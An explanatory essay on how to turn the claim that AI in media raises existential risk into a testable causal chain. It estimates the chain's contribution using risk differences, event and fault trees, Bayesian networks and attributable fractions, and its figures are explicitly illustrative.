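The word "AI" also covers autonomous weapons and the race to build AGI, which could lead to war without affecting trust. The running example is about AI in media, which here means chatbots, the software that ranks posts in feeds, and synthetic media (realistic images, video and voices generated by software). The sentence therefore becomes "AI in media erodes trust, which makes war more likely".

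"Trust" is harder to replace, because people can lose trust in newspapers, vaccines or each other, with different results. The example instead uses hostility between supporters of rival parties. V-Dem, a research project that rates countries on many aspects of democracy, scores this hostility from 0 to 4. Our World in Data's *Political polarization score* (2025) reproduces the wording of each level. At 2, supporters of opposing camps are as likely to be friendly to each other as hostile. At 3 they are more likely to be hostile, and at 4 they generally are. "Severe" can reasonably start at 3.

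A single bad year might only reflect a bitter election, so the state also needs a minimum duration. The example takes its two-year minimum from *What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?* (McCoy and Press, 2022), which compared episodes in which a democracy stayed at a "pernicious" level of polarization for at least that long. Democracy Digest's *How pernicious polarization drives democratic erosion* counts 52 such episodes since 1950.

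Surveys offer another measure. MIDEM (2024), a research centre in Dresden, asked people to rate opposing groups on a "feeling thermometer" from −5 (very cold) to +5 (very warm), then calculated the difference between the two ratings. Someone who gives one side +4 and the other −3 scores 7 out of a possible 10. MIDEM asked about people on either side of issues such as immigration, but the same question works for party supporters. This measure is closer to affective polarization than V-Dem's scale is, because it captures feelings rather than behaviour. The two measures could change differently over time, so an analyst should choose between them before looking at the data.

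"More likely" needs a period. The engineer Martin Hellman, who has written about the risk of nuclear deterrence failing, refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it has no meaning until somebody says over what time. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, give the formula for an event that occurs at a constant rate of λ per year:

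P(at least one in t years) = 1 − e^(−λt)

At a rate of 0.01 per year, the probability is about 1 per cent over one year, 9.5 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore give very different probabilities if they are considering different periods.

The claim that the war becomes more likely also needs a stated alternative for comparison. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has questioned the point of estimating a causal effect that is not well defined, since policymakers couldn't turn the result into an intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes him while arguing for a broader approach that does not tie causes so closely to human interventions. But the narrower approach suits this chain, because its defenders want somebody to change something. A set of changes that identifiable companies could make is a better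 comparison than "a world without AI", which nobody can bring about and which would differ in too many other ways.

With these replacements, the slogan becomes two clumsy but testable claims. First, the United States is more likely to score 3 or higher for two years in a row if AI in media stays at its 2026 level until the end of 2036 than if it stays at a stated lower level. Second, the United States is more likely to fight another great power by the end of 2036 if it has two such years in a row than if it does not.

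### The five states of the running example

Treating the other steps the same way gives the whole chain. B could name any nuclear-armed power, but the answer would differ by country, so the example names one.

| State | What counts | Where and when | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI-driven media | Feeds, chatbots and synthetic media stay at their 2026 level | United States, 2027–2036 | The largest platforms show posts in order of time and do not recommend synthetic media; the main chatbots do not write political messages aimed at individual voters |
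| B. Severe partisan hostility | V-Dem score of 3 or higher for two consecutive years | United States, 2027–2036, before any war in C | A lower score, or only one year at 3 |
| C. Great-power war | American forces fight Chinese or Russian forces directly, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in 12 months | Anywhere, starting by the end of 2036 | Peace, a crisis, a proxy war or a brief clash |
| D. Large nuclear exchange | Two states fire on each other and at least 100 nuclear weapons explode | Anywhere, starting by the end of 2036 | No nuclear use, or a smaller attack |
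| E. Existential catastrophe | Extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia | Worldwide, from events that begin by the end of 2036 | Any outcome from which humanity recovers, even after billions of deaths |

A describes a setting that people can choose, while B to E are uncertain. A also assumes that AI in media will stay the same for ten years, which it won't. Without that assumption, though, the chain would no longer start from harms that AI causes now.

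Some of the thresholds are arbitrary, and moving them changes the result. Baum and colleagues class the Korean War as a proxy war, although Chinese and American soldiers fought each other there in large numbers. Someone who counts great-power wars since 1945 will find one or none, depending on whether they treat China as a great power in 1950. Baum and colleagues also define nuclear war as any nuclear attack by one state on another, so a single weapon is enough, and an estimate based on their definition would be too high for D.

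B has a different problem if the United States already scores above 3 when the decade begins. B will then probably come true at either level of A, and the chain will show almost no effect even if the AI makes hostility considerably worse. An analyst who finds this should raise the threshold or replace the yes-or-no state with several bands of hostility.

Nobody can fully observe E, because a historian in 2150 might see that civilisation had not recovered but could not see that it never would. Forecasters therefore need a stand-in, such as the share of people alive and the state of industry a century after the exchange, and they have to argue separately that the stand-in implies permanence.

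### How finely to divide the chain

A storyteller could add many more steps between B and C, such as Congress deadlocking, a rival government deciding that America is weak, a crisis beginning over Taiwan, and leaders rejecting a compromise. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, offer working rules for deciding which steps to include. They split a step until an expert could estimate each part, but stop when choosing particular parts would cause more error than estimating the whole step. They leave out steps that aren't necessary for the outcome and steps that would count an earlier obstacle twice.

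By these rules, the analyst should drop the deadlocked Congress from the chain. Hostility might also lead to war because a president wants a distraction, or because a foreign leader expects a divided country not to fight. If the chain requires the deadlock, it leaves out these routes, and the analyst will underestimate the link from B to C. If the analyst instead estimates directly how much B raises the probability of C, the estimate can include all of these routes.

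Splitting a step helps most when some of the pieces have happened before. Hellman's model of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, as Baum and colleagues describe it, has four steps: an initiating event, a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale nuclear war. Such a crisis has never led to nuclear war, so counting wars would suggest a probability of zero. Hellman instead counted the earlier steps and estimated 0.06 initiating events a year, a third of which become crises. These figures come from just three events, and for each of the last two steps he could only try probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5. Even so, the split shows which steps can be estimated from past events. Anyone who studies D closely will probably want to divide it in the same place, between first use and escalation.

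More steps also mean more ways for the steps to depend on each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45. Most current models assume the parameters are independent. Some workshop participants doubted that extra detail was worth having when the data are poor, because it can give a false sense of accuracy. Five states seem about right for a first attempt at this chain.

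### Triggers and weakened capacity

For a divided country to go to war, something has to start the fight, perhaps a collision between warships, and then the people in charge have to fail to stop it. Much like Kasirzadeh's scenario, the Cascade Institute (2025), a Canadian research centre, distinguishes slow stresses from the fast triggers that turn them into a crisis. It considers triggers largely random in time and place, while researchers can track and model stresses.

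Partisan hostility in B is mainly a stress. Suppose that two serious crises between great powers will arise in the decade regardless of what people see on their phones, and that 2 per cent of such crises become wars if the country is united and 4 per cent if it is divided. With these invented numbers, hostility doubles the chance that each crisis becomes a war but doesn't cause any crises. Someone who searched the historical record for wars that began with a partisan quarrel would find none and might wrongly conclude that hostility was harmless.

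AI in media could also supply the trigger, for example through a fake video of a president ordering an attack. This route goes directly from A to C. It doesn't require hostility between parties, so better civic relations would not block it. An analyst should write it as a separate link, because otherwise evidence about deepfakes in a crisis can seem to support a claim about years of angry feeds.

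### Three ways to draw the chain

Risk analysts have standard diagrams for this kind of problem, called event trees and fault trees. According to Jackson and colleagues, the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* of American nuclear power plants was the first large-scale use of these diagrams to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

An event tree starts from a cause and works forward. It begins on the left at A and forks into "B happens" and "B does not happen". Each branch forks again for C, then for D, then for E, which gives 16 endings on the right. The analyst finds the probability of an ending by multiplying the conditional probabilities along its branches. The sequence probability is the probability of the one ending in which B, C, D and E all happen. E occurs in eight of the endings, including some with no partisan hostility and no war. The analyst has to draw the tree twice, once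 with A at its present level and once at the lower level, because a single tree cannot show what the AI changes.

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward to its possible causes. Baum and colleagues' model puts nuclear war at the top, with two causes beneath it: a state strikes first on purpose, or it strikes because it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack. In 1995, for instance, a Norwegian research rocket looked to the Russians like an incoming missile. A deliberate strike can follow a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without war, any of which can escalate intentionally or inadvertently. The full model has 14 scenarios, and the great-power war in the running example is only one route to nuclear war.

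"Gates" connect the boxes. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one thing is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities p and q, the rules are:

AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a deliberate strike had a probability of 4 per cent and a mistaken one 1 per cent, the OR gate would give 4.96 per cent. This assumes that the two are independent, which they are not really, because international tension makes both more likely. An OR gate can also include a "leak", an allowance for causes nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, which seems risky for a chain about society, where unlisted causes may well outnumber the listed ones.

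Reading the chain backward shows which states the outcome requires. C is not required for D, since a false alarm could start an exchange in peacetime. D is not required for E, since a pandemic could also destroy humanity's potential. B is not required for C either. The running example is therefore only one route to catastrophe, so its sequence probability is not the total probability of catastrophe.

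A Bayesian network, the third kind of diagram, replaces the branches with circles and arrows. The chain from A to E becomes five circles, each with an arrow to the next. A sixth circle can represent an economic slump, with arrows to both B and C, because a slump might embitter voters and also set governments against each other. Each circle has a table giving the probability of its event for every combination of the circles that point to it. The table for C has four rows: hostility with a slump, hostility without one, a slump without hostility, and neither. With ten such causes it would have 1,024 rows, so these networks become hard to fill in as causes are added.

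Leaving out an arrow is also a causal claim. Without an arrow from A to C, the network implies that AI in media affects war only through partisan hostility. The fake presidential order is a counterexample. A critic can therefore challenge a network by looking for missing arrows, which is much harder to do with a narrative.

Each of these diagrams needs evidence from elsewhere. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that quantitative risk analysis can be very uncertain and depend heavily on its assumptions.

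### Unrolling a loop

Angry people share angry posts, the ranking software learns to promote these posts, and the feed makes people angrier. A diagram of this process needs one arrow from anger to the feed and another from the feed back to anger. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop, because each probability would depend on itself.

The usual solution is to divide time into periods and draw a separate circle for each state in each period. With two-year periods, the feeds of 2027–28 affect hostility in 2027–28, which affects the feeds of 2029–30, and so on. All arrows then point forward or stay within a period, so the loop becomes a long chain. Hostility in each period also needs an arrow to hostility in the next, because people who loathe each other in 2028 will mostly still do so in 2029. A war can have an arrow to later hostility too, since it might unite the country or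 split it further.

This requires the analyst to define the comparison more precisely. If companies change their feeds once in 2027 and then let the software adapt to users again, the loop may restore much of the old pattern. If they hold the feeds at the lower level for the whole decade, hostility can no longer affect the feeds, and the analyst should delete the arrows from B to later versions of A. The running example uses the second comparison, which will probably show a larger effect.

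Time-indexing makes the diagram much larger. Five states over five periods make 25 circles and 300 pairs. Using the same probability tables in every period reduces the work, but assumes that society responds to AI in 2036 as it did in 2027. Jackson and colleagues consider time-indexing feasible, but warn that it adds many parameters and much uncertainty. They suggest that modellers could instead keep a simple model and update it often, or simulate many individual actors. For the running example, it makes sense to start with the simple chain and unroll only the loop between A and B, where data arrive every year.

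### How AI risk modellers do it

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks each of six risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and then draws one example scenario as a flowchart. The format suits a biological attack well: the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass death. Chin admits that the categories fit geopolitical risk, the closest of the six to the running example, less easily. There the hazard is a "destabilized geopolitical environment", the consequence is war, and the event "could be triggered by any event". Without a threshold for the event, nobody could tell from the flowchart whether the scenario had begun. Chin also assigns no probabilities.

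Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, go on to numbers. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all of these without AI, using historical records where they exist.
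4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, usually its scores on benchmark tests.
5. Ask experts how a system with a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a figure for total risk.

For a cyberattack on a bank, this yields a statement such as "there is a 10 per cent chance of more than a billion dollars of damage this year". The third step is the most useful for other chains because the modeller must estimate the danger that would exist anyway, which advocates of the risk-factor argument have rarely done.

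Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. They think it should also work for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But they expressly do not claim that it applies to more diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption. The running example is a risk of this kind.

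### Why diffuse harms are harder

Murray and colleagues consider the method suitable for risks that have an actor, a sequence of distinct steps and a measurable harm. A foreign agency that floods an election with deepfakes would qualify, and the method might estimate how many voters the deepfakes reached. The rest of the running example lacks these features. No one is trying to bring about E, so there are no attackers or attempts to count. Hostility grows gradually among millions of people, with no particular moment at which it succeeds or fails. The final harm has no precedent to measure.

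A baseline is also harder to find for ranked feeds than for AI-assisted attacks on banks. Investigators kept records of bank attacks from before criminals had AI, but Americans have had ranked feeds for well over a decade, and the years before them differed in many other ways. Murray and colleagues look one year ahead, while a causal chain through politics may require looking ten years ahead.

People also respond to attempts to reduce the harm. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that a rule about AI becomes part of the system it regulates, and that the worst harms often arise indirectly, as people adapt. If platforms showed posts in chronological order, for example, propagandists could post more often. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) identifies AI built into large platforms as a source of feedback loops. These are strong objections to a chain that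 somebody draws once and never revises, but weaker ones to a network with time periods. Such a network can include responses like the propagandists' extra posts, though only if its author thought of them.

Jackson and colleagues consider only catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, leaving out matters such as job losses. Even for these easier cases, they find no agreement on which diagram suits which risk, how much detail to include, or how to tell whether a set of scenarios covers enough of the danger. A model that covers only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk. Modellers also cannot check their predictions against catastrophes that have not occurred.

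Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models might produce different estimates of a risk but still show the same remedy reducing it most, and that could be enough for a decision. They also want modellers to record the evidence behind each assumption, so that others can see which estimates to revise when the facts change. For the running example, that record would begin with the choice of V-Dem's scale, the threshold of 3 and the missing arrow from A to C.

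## Work out how much the harm adds to the risk

The sequence probability is the probability that all five states happen. It is the wrong number for a risk-factor claim because it includes catastrophes that changing the feeds would not have prevented. In many versions of the coming decade, Americans would come to loathe each other whatever their phones showed them, and some of the wars that followed would have broken out even without that hostility.

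A risk factor matters because of what it adds. The right number is therefore the contribution, which compares the same decade at two levels of the factor:

contribution of A = P(E | A at its 2026 level) − P(E | A at the lower level)

If the probability of catastrophe is 169 in a million at the present level and 168 in a million at the lower one, AI in media adds one in a million to the risk. The other 168 in a million would remain whatever the companies did with their feeds.

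### Ord's imaginary button

In episode 72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, an interview about *The Precipice*, Ord explained how he measures a risk factor. He asks how much total existential risk would fall if great-power war were ruled out for the next century, and his rough answer is a tenth. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, great-power war contributes about one in 60.

This puts risk factors and direct risks on the same scale. Ord thinks the risk from asteroids is far below 1 per cent a century, so by his estimates a diplomat who eases tension between China and America is working on a larger problem than an astronomer who tracks asteroids. But the diplomat may achieve less if that tension is harder to reduce than the risk from asteroids.

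Ord also worries that people will use the idea to relabel whatever they already wanted to work on. Better education, for example, probably lowers existential risk somehow, but the effect may be small, or the problem may be so broad that one more project hardly changes it. Asking how much a harm adds to the risk helps prevent this relabeling.

His button removes the factor entirely, whereas the running example only lowers it. The level we compare against affects the size of the factor's contribution to the risk and can change its sign. In *The Precipice*, Ord allows for factors that raise the risk over one part of their range and lower it over another. Partisan conflict could be one of these, since a country may blunder into a war if its parties hate each other and may slide into dictatorship if it has no opposition.

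### Differences, ratios and shares

Suppose the probability of a great-power war this decade is 3 per cent without severe partisan hostility and 4 per cent with it. The risk difference is one percentage point. The relative risk, which divides one probability by the other, is 1.33, so a newspaper could correctly report that hostility makes war a third more likely. But the relative risk would be the same if the probability rose from 3 in a billion to 4 in a billion. An analyst therefore needs the starting probability to calculate the risk difference from the relative risk. In this example, 0.03 × (1.33 − 1) is about 0.01, or one percentage point.

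Epidemiologists often report a share instead, the attributable fraction. For a disease D, the formula is:

attributable fraction = (P(D) − P(D | no exposure)) / P(D)

If severe hostility has a probability of 45 per cent, the overall probability of war is 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 3 = 3.45 per cent. Without hostility it would be 3 per cent, so the fraction attributable to hostility is 0.45 / 3.45, or 13 per cent. Ord's "a tenth" is a fraction of this kind, and his "one in 60" is the corresponding risk difference.

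As Levine (2006) points out in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, such shares, calculated for one cause at a time, usually add up to more than 100 per cent. If hostility's share of the danger is 13 per cent, the shares for other causes can therefore total more than 87 per cent. The shares overlap because most harms need several causes at once. In a model that the epidemiologist Rothman proposed in 1976, and which *Educational note* summarises, a disease results from a combination of component causes that are sufficient only together. A younger woman's heart attack might require both smoking and oral contraceptives, along with other factors. If removing either would have prevented the heart attack, it counts in full towards the share for each.

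Similarly, a war that needed both a divided America and a collision between warships would count fully towards the risk from each. One researcher could therefore attribute 60 per cent of existential risk to great-power rivalry, another could attribute 60 per cent to weak institutions, and both could be right. But these shares can't be added to estimate how much risk a programme against both would remove, since it couldn't remove 120 per cent. Ord makes the same point with his buttons. After somebody presses one, the next may remove less risk than it would have alone.

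Levine gives two other reasons for caution. First, a broad definition of the exposure can inflate the attributable fraction. Being older than 15 has an attributable fraction of nearly 100 per cent for breast cancer, but knowing this doesn't help anyone prevent the disease. Having an army would be a similarly unhelpful risk factor for war. Second, the fraction assumes that the exposed group's risk can be reduced to the unexposed group's without changing anything else. In Levine's example, reducing obesity by persuading people to eat differently would have a very different effect on deaths from reducing it by liposuction. Partisan hostility could likewise fall because platforms changed their feeds or because a government banned the opposition, and these changes would affect the probability of war differently.

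For a causal chain, the risk difference has the further advantage that it multiplies from link to link.

### Why the differences multiply

Take only A, B and C. Let b₁ be the probability of severe hostility with AI in media at its present level, and b₀ the probability at the lower level. Let c₁ be the probability of war with severe hostility, and c₀ the probability without it. War can follow either way, so at the present level of AI:

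P(C) = b₁c₁ + (1 − b₁)c₀ = c₀ + b₁(c₁ − c₀)

At the lower level, b₀ replaces b₁ and everything else stays the same:

P(C) = c₀ + b₀(c₁ − c₀)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c₀, the wars that would happen without severe hostility:

contribution of A to C = (b₁ − b₀) × (c₁ − c₀)

If A affects C only through B, A's contribution to C is the risk difference of A on B times the risk difference of B on C. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the same product as a special case of a general formula for effects that pass through an intermediate state.

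The product measures a causal effect only under certain conditions. The textbook treats A and B as if they were randomly assigned among cases with the same background. Otherwise, an economic slump that caused both hostility and war would make c₁ − c₀ look larger than the effect of hostility. The textbook applies the rule separately to each kind of background and then averages the results. The derivation above also uses the same c₁ and c₀ at both levels of AI, which would be wrong if a fake video could start a war without partisan hostility.

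For a longer chain, the analyst can treat the effect of A on C as a single link and repeat the argument with D, then with E. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) gives the general result that, in a chain of yes-or-no states, the average effect of the first state on the last is the product of the average effects of the links. The links can have different strengths, but each state must depend only on the one before it. In the running example, this requires a nuclear exchange to be equally likely to end in existential catastrophe whether or not a divided country fought the war that led to it. That is questionable, since a divided country might also recover less well.

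A chain's contribution to the risk is the product of its links' effects, so it shrinks quickly as links are added. Raising the next state's probability by ten percentage points would be a striking finding in any of the fields concerned, but four such links together add only one in 10,000 to the probability of catastrophe. If any link has no effect, the whole contribution is zero. If one link has the opposite effect, perhaps because leaders of divided countries avoid foreign wars, AI-driven media lowers the risk by this route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) insists for a similar reason that each arrow in a pathway needs its own empirical or theoretical argument.

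### The running example in numbers

The values below illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. In the first row, "without" means AI in media is at the lower level.

| Link | Probability without the cause | Probability with the cause | Risk difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B (hostility) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.125 |
| B to C (war) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.33 |
| C to D (nuclear exchange) | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 21 |
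| D to E (existential catastrophe) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | undefined |

The zero in the last row leaves out catastrophes unrelated to a nuclear exchange, such as an engineered pandemic. If the chain doesn't affect them, including them would raise the risk equally at both levels of AI, so they would cancel in the subtraction.

The contribution is the product of the four risk differences:

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.000001, or one in a million per decade.

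It may help to picture a million versions of the decade. Reducing AI in media from its present level to the lower one spares 50,000 of them from severe hostility. Of those 50,000, 1,500 then have a great-power war instead of 2,000, so the change prevents 500 wars. In 52 or 53 of those 500 versions, there would have been a large nuclear exchange during the war. Two or three of the 500 still have one in peacetime, so the change prevents 50 exchanges. One in 50 of these would have ended in existential catastrophe, so the change prevents one catastrophe across the million versions.

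The sequence probability at the present level of AI uses the "with" column:

0.45 × 0.04 × 0.105 × 0.02 ≈ 0.000038, or about 38 in a million.

The table shows why the two results differ by a factor of 37.8. Severe hostility has a probability of 0.45, but AI accounts for only 0.05 of that 0.45, which makes a factor of nine. War in a divided country has a probability of 0.04, and hostility accounts for 0.01 of that 0.04, which makes a factor of four. The link from war to nuclear exchange contributes a factor of only 1.05, because an exchange is rare without a war, and the last link doesn't contribute to the difference. The sequence probability is most misleading when the states in the chain are common for other reasons, as political division is.

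Comparing the sequence probability at both levels of AI does not solve the problem. At the lower level, the probability is 0.40 × 0.04 × 0.105 × 0.02, or about 34 in a million, which suggests that the change prevents roughly four catastrophes. But some of the versions in which the change prevents hostility still reach a catastrophe another way, through a war between less divided countries or a false alarm in peacetime, so they still count toward the total.

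The sequence probability equals the contribution when each state is impossible without the one before it. Murray and colleagues describe a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that an AI capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. This is reasonable for an attack that nobody could carry out without AI. But criminals committed bank fraud before AI, so applying the formula there would attribute to AI losses that would have occurred anyway. Murray and colleagues' own method includes a baseline to separate those losses from the ones AI adds.

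If every link raises the risk, a chain cannot add more risk than its sequence probability, which is the probability that every step happens with the cause present. If that probability is negligible, the analyst can drop the chain without estimating any risk differences.

The contribution is the right measure for a foundation deciding whether to pay for better feeds, because the foundation needs to know how much they would prevent. It may give the feeds too little blame for a historian explaining a war, who would care about the part they played. AI-driven anger might, for example, help start a war that would otherwise have begun a year later over something else. Epidemiologists recognise the same problem. As *Sufficient component cause simulations* explains, several sufficient combinations of causes may be complete by the time anyone observes a person's disease, although only the first to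 be completed produced it. The number of cases in which an exposure played a part can therefore exceed the number that removing it would prevent.

Multiplying relative risks along the chain is another mistake, because most hostility, most wars and many exchanges in the example have other causes. Raising AI in media from the lower level to the present level increases the probability of a nuclear exchange from 0.0084 to 0.00845, or by about 0.6 per cent. Multiplying the first three relative risks in the table gives 31.5, which would mean that an exchange became more than thirty times as likely.

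### More routes and more catastrophes

The figure of one in a million covers only one route, and AI in media could add to the risk through others. Suppose that convincing fake videos also raise the probability of a great-power war by a tenth of a percentage point, regardless of how hostile voters are to each other. This adds 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.02, or two in a million, and brings the total to three in a million. Although the effect on war is small, this route adds more risk than the one through hostility because it has one fewer link. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one pathway does not settle how large the overall risk is until somebody has examined the alternatives.

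Each state can also raise the risk of several catastrophes. For example, a divided legislature might fail to regulate dangerous AI systems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's estimate that unaligned AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming century, or roughly one in 100 per decade if the risk is spread evenly. If severe hostility raised that decade's risk by 1 per cent, from 0.0100 to 0.0101, AI in media would contribute another 0.05 × 0.0001, or five in a million. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord suggested that climate change might matter mainly by straining governments and so raising the largest risks by perhaps a tenth. He guessed that it contributed between 0.1 and 1 per cent over the century as a risk factor, compared with 0.1 per cent as a direct risk.

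Ord's estimate for great-power war shows how much an assessment can miss by following a single route. In the illustrative numbers, war contributes 0.0345 × 0.10 × 0.02, or about 69 in a million per decade. Ord's estimate of one in 60 per century is about 1,670 in a million per decade, some 24 times as much. He was considering all the effects of the threat of war, including less cooperation between countries and the building of more weapons. If war contributed as much as he thinks, and its contribution rose in proportion to the probability of war, the contribution of AI in media through hostility would rise from one in a million to about 24 in a million. This calculation mixes invented numbers with one person's rough guess, so it supports no conclusion about the true risk. But an assessment that stops at nuclear war could easily be too low by a factor of ten.

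### When two harms add more than their sum

Bales considers it plausible, though not certain, that AI harms will do much more damage together than separately. Multiplying probabilities can produce this effect without any special synergy. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent probability of a serious crisis this decade, and a 10 per cent probability of losing control of a crisis if it has one. Disinformation raises the first probability to 30 per cent, and exhausted institutions raise the second to 30 per cent.

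| | Institutions in good order | Institutions exhausted |
|---|---|---|
| Little disinformation | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% | 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% |
| Much disinformation | 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% | 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% |

Each harm alone adds two percentage points, but together they add eight, because the disinformation causes more crises and the weakened institutions fail to contain more of them. Studies that examine one harm at a time in an otherwise healthy society would find a total of four points and miss half of the added risk.

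An analyst can make the opposite mistake by starting from the world that has both harms. Removing either one lowers the risk from 9 to 3 per cent, so each harm's attributable fraction is 67 per cent. Adding the two six-point reductions gives 12 points, more than the whole 9 per cent. Bales notes in passing that his claim requires care to avoid this kind of double counting. The safest approach is to report all four cells of the table and to state which other harms are present when giving one harm's contribution.

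Ord is sceptical of arguments that depend on "double catastrophes". If two independent disasters each have a probability of one in 100, both happen in only one in 10,000 cases, so their interaction has to be enormous to matter. This is a strong objection to a story about an extreme climate shock followed by an unrelated pandemic, but a weaker one to slow harms such as distrust or weak institutions, which may last for decades and can make any crisis worse. The added risk depends on how likely the harms are to coincide. Ord said he would welcome attempts to build a stronger case for such arguments.

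Harms can also feed back on each other. Bales's example is disinformation that weakens the economy, leaving more people unemployed, alienated and ready to believe further disinformation. If each round of the loop has a fraction r of the previous round's effect, the total effect is the first round's effect multiplied by 1 / (1 − r). That multiplier is 1.25 when r is 0.2, 2 when r is 0.5, and 10 when r is 0.9. This fits Bales's remark that loops are most worrying when they weaken slowly from one round to the next. But an estimate of AI's total effect on hostility over a decade should already include these rounds, so the analyst should not apply the multiplier to it.

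### Thresholds and time

A yes-or-no state can hide a threshold. Suppose the probability of war is 3 per cent when hostility is below 3.5 on V-Dem's scale and 10 per cent otherwise, and that AI in media raises the score by 0.1. If the score would otherwise have been 3.0, the extra 0.1 has no effect on the probability of war. If it would have been 3.45, the extra 0.1 adds seven percentage points. If an analyst knows only that the score will be between 3 and 4, with every value equally likely, there is a one-in-ten chance that the extra 0.1 crosses the threshold. The expected increase in the probability of war is then 0.7 percentage points, 14 times the effect of AI on war in the running example. Small increases in hostility can therefore matter even when the threshold's level is unknown, but someone still has to show that a threshold exists.

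The contribution also grows with time. If AI in media added one in a million every decade for a century, it would add about ten in a million in total. A single decade of divisive feeds could also have later effects, because people may stay hostile to each other after companies change the software. If the extra hostility lasted for two further decades at full strength, the first decade's feeds would contribute about three in a million instead of one. Analysts should not extend either calculation very far into the future, because feeds, parties and arsenals will all be different in 2070. To get a figure for the century, they should estimate the risk differences afresh for each period.

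## Estimate each link

The running example has so far used invented risk differences. An analyst can replace one with an estimate in four steps: find out how often the outcome happens without the cause, look for the best evidence that the cause changes that frequency, adjust the evidence for differences in scale and setting, and state a range.

### The four steps on one link

An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in comparable past cases. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, a forecaster passes on a mentor's advice to start with the base rate and update it as news comes in. Deciding which cases are comparable takes judgment. If the Korean War counts as a great-power war, there has been one in the 81 years since 1945, or about 12 per cent per decade. Without it there have been none, and the analyst needs a different method.

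A base rate usually mixes cases with and without the cause, so the analyst has to split it. Suppose the overall probability of war is P, a country is severely divided a fraction b of the time, and division multiplies the probability of war by R. The probability of war without division is then:

c₀ = P / (1 − b + bR)

With P at 3.45 per cent, b at 0.45 and R at 1.33, this gives back the 3 per cent in the running example.

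The link from AI-driven media to hostility illustrates the other steps. Suppose a six-week experiment finds that people who switch to a chronological feed become 2 degrees less hostile on a 100-degree thermometer, give or take 1 degree. The link concerns a whole country over ten years. The analyst might guess that the effect over a decade is between half and four times the six-week effect, and that the effect on a country is between half and twice the effect on scattered individuals. Applied to the 2-degree estimate, these guesses give a range from 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 degrees to 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 degrees. If each degree changes the probability of severe hostility by one percentage point, the risk difference is between 0.5 and 16 percentage points.

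Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the range, because the two guesses are unlikely to both be that far off in the same direction. Even so, most of the uncertainty comes from the two adjustments, which the experiment did not study, and little comes from the experiment's own margin of error.

### What each kind of study can show

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets the new feed, so the groups should differ on average only in what they see. Such experiments give the best evidence that a cause has an effect at all, but researchers can't randomly assign countries to severe division or war. Even for feeds, the result is an average across participants, and an average effect of zero can hide some people growing angrier while others calm down.

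In a natural experiment, an accident determines which people or places end up in each group. For example, a telephone company might bring fast internet to one valley years before the next because the ground was easier to dig. Such accidents can affect whole towns for years, which brings the evidence closer to the claim. But the method depends on the accident being as good as random. If the company went first to the richer valleys, any difference in hostility may come from wealth. The political scientist Andrew Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, recommends checking how the groups were actually formed.

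Comparisons between countries have the right scale, since partisan hostility and war both happen to countries, but they make it easy to mistake correlation for causation. Bennett gives the example of a barometer, whose readings change with the weather without causing it. Ranked feeds could similarly accompany hostility without causing it if they spread fastest in countries that were already dividing for other reasons. Causation could also run the other way, with angry publics creating the demand for angry media.

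A case study can show the steps by which a cause led to an outcome in one country, such as the war in Syria, which an average effect can't explain. But one case can't establish an average effect. These methods go wrong in different ways, so three studies that agree are better evidence for a link if they use different methods.

### From weeks to decades

Over a longer period, the effect of a feed could fade as people get used to it, or it could build up. A simple model shows why a short experiment cannot settle which. Suppose a feed adds a degrees of hostility each week, and a fraction d of the accumulated hostility fades each week. After n weeks the total effect is:

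a × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d

In the long run the effect approaches a/d, where a is the amount added each week and d is the fraction that fades each week. If 0.5 degrees is added each week and 10 per cent fades, the effect is 2.3 degrees after six weeks and 5 degrees in the long run. If only 1 per cent fades, it is 2.9 degrees after six weeks and 50 degrees in the long run. Few experiments could distinguish 2.3 from 2.9 degrees, yet the long-run effects differ by a factor of ten.

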